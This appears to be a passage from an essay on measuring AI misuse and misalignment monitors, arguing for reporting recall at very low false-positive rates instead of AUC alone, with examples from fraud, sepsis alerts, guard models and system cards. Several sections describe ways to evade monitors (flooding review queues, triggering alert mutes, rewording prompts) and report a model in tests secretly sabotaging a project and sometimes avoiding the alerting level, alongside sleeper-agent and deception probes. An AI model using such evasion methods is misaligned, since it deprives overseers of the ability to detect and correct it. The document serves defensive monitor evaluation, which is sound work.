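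Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found that scattering known targets through the task, again with feedback, reduced misses. The benefit depended on how often the same kind of target appeared among the planted ones, so planting only scams probably won't help reviewers spot weapons.

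Another option is to have two people read each conversation. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting targets was no more sensitive than this kind of double review. Double review halves the number of conversations the team can read, but with monitor B the loss is small, because 44 of the 48 harmful conversations in its top 1,000 are also in its top 500. If each reviewer independently recognises 80% of harmful conversations, one reader for each of 1,000 conversations would find 38, and two readers for each of 500 would find 42. Double review finds more as long as each reviewer recognises less than about 90%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because reviewers may miss the same conversations. In one of the seven attempts, pairs of people searched together and found no more of the rare targets.

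Reviewers may also suffer from alert fatigue, which worried Axelsson. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where an earlier alert produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. For the replacement, the hospital chose a threshold meant to avoid this and accepted 76% recall, just short of its 80% target. A fixed review budget limits how many alerts people see but not the share that are false, which is still 95% with monitor B.

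### Card fraud and the alerts people can check

Credit-card fraud teams work under much the same constraint as the team in the running example. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues say that the best system detects the most fraud within the alert budget. In their 2017 paper, they measure this by precision among the *k* alerts investigators can check. They prefer to count cards rather than transactions, because an investigator who phones a cardholder checks all the card's recent transactions.

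They tested classifiers on more than 75 million real transactions, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, and assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. The classifiers differed in their training data, which could include investigators' recent verdicts and older transactions labeled after a week's delay. The table gives the daily averages for 2014–2015.

| Classifier trained on | AUC | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked |
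|---|---|---|
| All transactions from the past week, as if every label were known | 0.96 | 30 |
| Verdicts and older transactions separately, averaging the two scores | 0.94 | 37 |
| Older transactions only | 0.94 | 25 |
| Verdicts and older transactions mixed together | 0.91 | 25 |
| Verdicts only | 0.87 | 32 |

The classifier with the highest AUC finds seven fewer fraudulent cards a day than the one that finds the most. The highest-AUC classifier is hypothetical, since no bank knows every label within a week, but the bottom row shows a similar mismatch. The classifier trained only on verdicts has by far the lowest AUC, yet it finds more fraud than three of the other four. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that training on mostly genuine transactions helps a classifier rank all transactions, whereas training on risky ones helps it rank the few that investigators will see.

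This is better evidence about review budgets than most tests of AI monitors, because it uses real traffic with its natural base rate and a fixed number of daily checks. It also suggests that AI teams should train monitors on their reviewers' verdicts. But verdicts cover only what an earlier monitor flagged, so a monitor trained on them alone might never learn to detect harm that the earlier monitor missed. Averaging the two classifiers reduces this risk and helps with drift. When the researchers created a sudden change by joining non-consecutive months of data, card precision fell by 12.5% for the classifier trained only on older transactions and by 7.7% for the combination.

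### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Epic's sepsis model, a widely used alert, performed badly outside its developer's tests. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated it on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis, at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The AUC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. At the threshold tested, the model gave alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the alerted hospitalisations involved sepsis, and 1 in 38 involved a patient with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

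An AUC of 0.63 is plainly poor, so it did not mislead anyone at Michigan. The problem was that hundreds of hospitals were using the model when it could perform so much worse elsewhere than the developer's figure suggested. Some of the gap came from labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis.

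Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, using a threshold in each that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
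| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall (0–100 scale) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one everywhere, but one hospital's threshold could have been far from right for another. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but Oregon had the highest precision because sepsis was more than three times as common there. Staff would also have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours.

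A model's measured performance can depend heavily on whether you count patients or alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned copy of the second version at three Massachusetts hospitals. Its AUC was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged each prediction separately. The first method gave 6 false alerts for every true one, and the second gave 24.

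Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it fires so that staff get fewer repeat alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour mute, AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. An AI team that stops flagging an account for a while after reviewers clear it would take the same risk. A user could trigger this pause on purpose by first doing something that looks suspicious but is harmless.

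### When people adapt to the monitor

Fraud is a closer comparison than sepsis here, because fraudsters, like people misusing AI, change their methods to avoid detection. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues count these changes among the main causes of drift. The investigators they describe keep adding rules against new kinds of fraud and removing rules that raise too many false alarms. Someone misusing a chatbot may adapt faster than a card thief, since rewording a request takes almost no effort, while a bank blocks a stolen card as soon as it detects fraud.

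Recall measured on known attacks probably overstates recall on new ones. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors on published jailbreaks whose attackers had made no attempt to evade them, so recall against determined attackers is probably even lower than the low figures they report. If reviewers find fewer harmful conversations, misuse might have declined, or people might have learned to keep their conversations' scores below the threshold. An attacker learns immediately from an automatic refusal that a prompt has failed, but learns less from a ban that follows a review a day later.

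Attackers can also exploit the queue. If reviewers read the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations each day, an attacker can push everything else out by sending 1,000 harmless conversations written to score very high. A fixed threshold would at least make the flood visible, because there would be more flags than reviewers could read. Grouping flags by account, as fraud teams group them by card, would reduce the flood to one review unless the attacker uses many accounts.

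Updating the monitor against a new attack can weaken it against others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious example prompts that MTK relies on with prompts resembling SAA attacks, then reset the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. On Llama 3, recall for SAA attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced recall for SAA attacks from 44% to 32%, and for the other families from 47% to under 10%. After every update, the team needs to reset the threshold and measure recall again for each kind of attack.

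## What AI developers and researchers report

Until a team runs someone else's monitor on its own traffic, it can judge the monitor only by published figures. For the team in the running example, the most useful figure would be the share of harm caught when people review 0.1% of items. Developers rarely publish that figure, and they often don't publish AUC either. Papers on guard models mostly report F1 or the area under the precision-recall curve. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, give recall for one monitor and flag counts for another.

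### Guard models

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) presented Meta's first guard model. Experts labelled 13,997 prompts and a response to each, and the researchers kept a quarter of the data for testing. The main results were areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses. About 48% of the prompts were harmful, so the test set had roughly 1,800 benign prompts, and a 0.1% false-positive rate would allow only one false flag.

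An area of 0.945 gives almost no information about recall at that rate. If the two highest-scoring prompts in the test were benign and all the harmful ones came next, the area would be 0.99, but a threshold that allowed one false flag would catch nothing. In practice a monitor this good would probably catch something, but the area doesn't show how much. Monitors A and B have areas of 0.92 and 0.93 on a balanced test set, yet A catches 14% of the harm and B catches 48%.

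Inan and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve partly because, they say, it helps people select a threshold. The curve does help with that, but nobody can recover it from its area. They also report precision, recall and F1 in an appendix, because two rival systems didn't supply the probabilities needed to calculate an area.

*ShieldGemma* (2024) introduces three guard models from Google and evaluates them by the area under the precision-recall curve and by F1 at the threshold that maximizes it. The test set had 4,500 prompts and responses, about 41% of them harmful. On prompts, the largest model's best F1 was 0.830. If 41% of the prompts were harmful, a monitor could get that score by catching 71% of the harmful ones with no false positives, or by catching all of them and flagging 28% of the benign prompts.

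The best size of ShieldGemma depends on the metric. On both prompts and responses, the 27-billion-parameter model has the highest F1 and the 9-billion-parameter model has the largest area under the curve. The gaps are tiny, at most 0.011, but a team choosing between the models would want to know which one is ahead at its own review budget.

F1 scores listed together can also come from different kinds of threshold without any note of the difference. The same comparison lists OpenAI's moderation service with a best F1 of 0.254 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.588 on ToxicChat, a public set of user prompts. Both numbers can't come from the same set of scores, because a best F1 of 0.254 would limit the area to at most about 0.32. Google's team took its rivals' results on public benchmarks from earlier papers, so OpenAI's F1 probably comes from a fixed threshold, while ShieldGemma's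 comes from its best one. This makes the gap between them (0.254 against about 0.7) look larger than it should.

A third guard model has no adjustable threshold as its developers present it. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, built a model that answers yes or no, and they report F1. If it flagged 20,000 of the million conversations, the reviewers would have no scores for choosing which 1,000 to read. Google's team makes a similar complaint about monitors of this kind. (WildGuard's weights are public, so a developer could probably use the probability of a "yes" as a score.)

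Disputed labels and small samples also make such low false-positive rates hard to measure. Rao and colleagues had three people label each item in their main test set. The annotators' agreement on whether a response was harmful was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote and rechecked many of the labels, but at a 0.1% false-positive rate, a few disputed labels in a thousand can determine where the threshold is set. One of their comparisons, on jailbreaks and direct requests, used 250 benign prompts, so a single false flag meant a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

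Alibaba's Qwen3Guard falls between the two designs. Operators can treat its middle label, "controversial", as safe or unsafe, which gives it two operating points. Its developers also report F1.

Readers can't tell from these headline figures how much any of the guard models would catch at a 0.1% review rate. Even a full ROC curve from the same test sets would help only partly, because the benign examples are unusually hard. For ShieldGemma, Google's team mostly chose examples for human labeling that an older model was unsure about. All these models are free to download, so a team can score 100,000 of its own conversations to find the threshold that flags 0.1% of them. It would still need its own harmful examples to measure recall.

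### Probes and the sleeper-agent exchange

Research on probes relies on AUC much more. In 2024, Anthropic published a post about probes that detect sleeper agents, models trained to behave well until a trigger in the input makes them misbehave. The AUCs were between 97% and 99% in one graph and about 99% in two others. ROC curves this close to perfect are hard to tell apart, so Anthropic also enlarged the part of the plot with false-positive rates below 5%.

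A researcher with a background in differential privacy (the study of how to use data without exposing the people in it) replied in a post that year. The researcher pointed out that readers could use the graphs to estimate the probes' recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but not at 0.1%. The researcher asked anyone presenting a detector of misalignment to follow the recommendations of Carlini's group by reporting recall at fixed, very low false-positive rates and plotting the ROC curve with logarithmic axes.

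The post argued in part that if someone invents a better probe and both versions have an AUC of 99%, the improvement is hard to demonstrate. It would be easy if the first paper had reported its recall at 0.1%. A reply to the post agreed and supplied a logarithmic version of the headline plot and a table of recall at the suggested rates, 0.1% and 0.001%. Anyone who still has a monitor's scores can produce the same plot and table in minutes.

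The lower of those false-positive rates, 0.001%, is ambitious, though. It means one false flag in 100,000 benign items, and most research data sets contain far fewer items than that.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported both AUC and recall at a fixed false positive rate for its own deception probes in 2025. The AUCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Reporting recall at this threshold is much more informative than reporting AUC alone, but flagging 1% of a million ordinary conversations produces 10,000 flags, and recall can fall steeply at lower false positive rates. The best prompt-injection detector that Jacob and colleagues tested had 95% recall at a 1% false positive rate and 65% at 0.1%.

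Recall at 0.1% hardly matters for a probe that only feeds a second stage, as Google DeepMind's probe for Gemini does.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic comes closer to answering the question for its Constitutional Classifiers, because it measured how often they flag real traffic. The second version, described by Cunningham and colleagues, flagged 0.05% of that traffic, a rate that would fit the budget in the running example.

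The share of misuse the system catches is less certain than its flag rate. In a test on synthetic jailbreaks, the first version cut the attackers' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but such figures come from people or programs trying to break the system, so they are little evidence of what share of ordinary misuse it catches. The flag rate also includes correct flags, so it is an upper limit on how many benign exchanges the system interrupts per million. This hardly matters for a review team, since true and false flags take the same time to review.

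### The monitors in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier misuse monitor. A fast classifier picks out content about biology or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then decides whether to block it. On a deliberately difficult test set, the system had 94.8% recall for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity.

OpenAI gives no false-positive rate with these figures, and a monitor that flagged everything would have 100% recall. OpenAI also says that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledges that this can cause friction for benign users. Without a count of the benign requests blocked, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase comes from a better monitor rather than a lower threshold.

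Yet OpenAI reports both kinds of error for the model's own refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests and avoided refusing 98.9% of benign ones. A similar pair of numbers for the monitor would give at least one point on its ROC curve.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation that tested whether the model and its safeguards refused dangerous biology requests.

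| | Dangerous requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

The newer system refuses many more dangerous requests, but the table doesn't show that it is better at telling them from benign ones. If refusals came from a score with a spread like monitor A's, both rows would lie on almost the same ROC curve, with an AUC of about 0.97. Lowering the old system's threshold until it refused 4.7% of benign requests would then give about 86% recall. This is only a rough check, because the real systems don't work from a single score.

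OpenAI publishes flag rates for its misalignment monitor, which looks for an agent acting outside its user's intentions. OpenAI replayed the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and the monitor graded each result for severity from 0 to 4. The monitor gave 34 tasks, or 0.063%, a grade of 3 or above. At that rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 flags, which would fit the budget in the running example. Another 13.6% of tasks got a grade of 1 or 2, so flagging those too would add about 136,000 flags per million tasks.

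These rates help a team plan its workload, but they include false alarms and leave out whatever the monitor missed. Outside synthetic tests, every known grade of 4, the highest, has been a false alarm, though there may have been nothing that severe to find. OpenAI describes the thresholds for the version that monitors customers' agents as conservative and warns that this version may still miss misbehaviour, but it gives no error rate for either statement.

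GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 of the more serious flags on the same tasks, more than twice as many as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a public summary of the card, presents the drop as evidence of better alignment. It probably is, but flags can also drop because the monitor's recall has fallen. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, so some of the difference could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer catches.

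A monitor can also have lower recall at the threshold that alerts people than at the one used in a headline test. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to secretly sabotage a project in tests, a monitor tuned for high recall, with little concern for false alarms, missed almost nothing when it could see everything the model did. In the production system, only the top priority level pages the security team, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes avoided that level. Recall at the paging level indicates how much of this behavior the security team will hear about in time.

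### What the monitorability score hides

OpenAI's system cards also report monitorability, which is how well a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its written reasoning or its actions. They score it with g-mean², the product of recall and specificity. *CoT monitorability* recommends this score for comparing models that misbehave at different rates, and the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses it for that purpose.

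A score of 0.8 means that recall is between 80% and 100% and the false-positive rate is between 0% and 20%. The score would almost equal recall if the threshold allowed a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, but OpenAI doesn't fix the rate, so readers can't treat the score as recall.

GPT-5.4 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5 Thinking on three groups of tests. OpenAI also plotted recall and specificity separately, which showed that the scores fell for different reasons. Recall fell on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so the monitor missed more. Specificity fell instead on medical questions with missing evidence and on tests of biased memory.

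OpenAI's staff read the false positives from those last two groups. The monitor had correctly reported that the model discussed using a planted hint, but the test counted these flags as false because the hint hadn't changed the answer in the way the test required. OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't less monitorable on these questions, though the combined score alone suggested it was.

Small samples make some of the scores very uncertain. In one test of GPT-5.6 Sol, each data point had only two to five cases of misbehaviour, and OpenAI warned that the apparent decline was unreliable. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI left out results of this type with fewer than three such cases. Even with three cases, a monitor that catches all of them has a 95% confidence interval for recall of 29% to 100%.

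### Choosing a monitor and reporting on it

The table compares how developers report results for several of these monitors. Most of the test sets have a far higher proportion of harmful items than live traffic does, and too few benign items to measure a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Monitor | Headline metric | Operating point | Share of test items that are harmful | Benign test items | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
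| Llama Guard | Precision-recall area | In an appendix | 48% of prompts, 53% of responses | About 1,800 prompts and 1,600 responses | Prompt or response |
| WildGuard | F1 | Fixed by its yes-or-no answers | 50% in the jailbreak comparison | 250 in that comparison | Prompt or response |
| ShieldGemma | Best F1 and precision-recall area | Wherever F1 is highest | 41% | 2,671 | Prompt or response |
| Constitutional Classifiers, second version | Refusal rate on live traffic | Yes | As in live traffic | Live traffic | Exchange |
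| OpenAI's misuse monitor for GPT-5.6 | Recall | Recall only | Not given | Not given | Prompt, response or both |
| OpenAI's misalignment monitor for GPT-6 Astra | Flags by severity | Flag rate only | Unknown, as the tasks had no labels | Unknown | Last step of a coding task |

Developers may report a different metric from the one they used to make their choices. Google's team used validation data to select the best versions of ShieldGemma during training, but doesn't name the metric when describing that step. Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard on the smallest Llama 2 model mainly because it is easier and cheaper to run. When they tested a rival, Microsoft's content filter, which grades text from 0 to 6, they tried every threshold and kept the one with the highest average precision on each data set. This favored Microsoft's filter because they chose its threshold after seeing the results.

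OpenAI describes its misuse monitor in the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards but doesn't say how it chose the monitor or set the threshold, only that it trains and tunes the activation-based classifiers separately for each model. So there is no public evidence on whether AUC led OpenAI or Google to deploy the wrong monitor.

### The case for AUC in research papers

Researchers who publish a new kind of monitor usually don't know who will use it. One company might have people review 0.1% of traffic, while another might use the same probe as a first stage that sends 5% to the next stage. Recall measured at one company's rate would be of limited use to the other, whereas AUC at least doesn't favour either. AUC also varies less in small tests, which matters because many research data sets have only a few hundred benign items.

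Many papers also have purposes other than showing that a monitor works. The probes for sleeper agents were interesting mainly because they showed that a model's activations contain information about whether it is about to misbehave. An AUC of 99% is strong evidence of that, even if recall at 0.1% is low.

This is a good reason to report AUC, but not to report it alone. AUC can obscure a signal that appears only at low false-positive rates, as it did with the perplexity detector. Reporting recall at a few of those rates would show the signal, and researchers can calculate recall from the same scores they used for AUC.

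### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services that moderate content to report at least once a year on any automated tools they use to do so, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Small companies are mostly exempt. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report twice a year and break these indicators down by official EU language.

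The article doesn't specify which error rate to report. A platform could use the share of automated removals it later reversed, which approximates one minus precision but counts only the mistakes someone noticed. That figure doesn't measure how much harmful content the tool missed, and it depends on the base rate, so it can't be compared between platforms. The law was written for services that carry their users' content, so it fits a social network's filters better than a monitor that watches an AI agent. If an AI company reported this way, readers still couldn't work out recall at a 0.1% review rate.

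### A reporting template

A short table could give most of the missing information. Here is one for monitor B, based on an invented test with 400 harmful conversations and 100,000 conversations sampled from ordinary traffic.

| What to report | Monitor B |
|---|---|
| Unit | Whole conversation |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 63% (95% interval 58–68%) |
| Recall at 0.1% | 48% (43–53%) |
| Recall at 0.01% | 36% (30–42%) |
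| Benign items | 99,995 conversations, drawn at random from one week of live traffic |
| Harmful items | 400 conversations from past reviews and red-teaming, none used to train or choose the monitor |
| How the team set the threshold | At the score that the top 0.1% of the week's traffic exceeded, locked before measuring recall |
| Realised review rate | 0.10% over the following week, or 950 to 1,060 flags a day |
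| AUC, as a supplement | 0.910 (0.89–0.93) |

The three recalls let teams with other budgets use the same report. A team that can review only 0.05% of traffic can interpolate between the second and third figures and expect recall of about 44%. The intervals include error from setting each threshold and from having only 400 harmful conversations, so the interval is widest at 0.01%, where only ten benign conversations score above the threshold.

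The benign count is just under 100,000 because reviewers read the 150 highest-scoring conversations in the sample and removed the five that were harmful. If those five had stayed in, three or four would have been counted among the ten benign conversations allowed above the threshold at a 0.01% false-positive rate, and the threshold would have been set too high.

Many researchers will have no live traffic, so they can leave out the realised review rate and say where their benign items came from. They should also leave blank any recall their data can't support. With 1,800 benign prompts, as in the Llama Guard test, recall at 1% is a reasonable estimate, recall at 0.1% depends on one or two prompts, and recall at 0.01% can't be estimated. If a monitor gives so many benign items its top score that no threshold gets the rate down to 0.1%, the report should give the lowest rate the monitor can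 reach and the recall at that rate.
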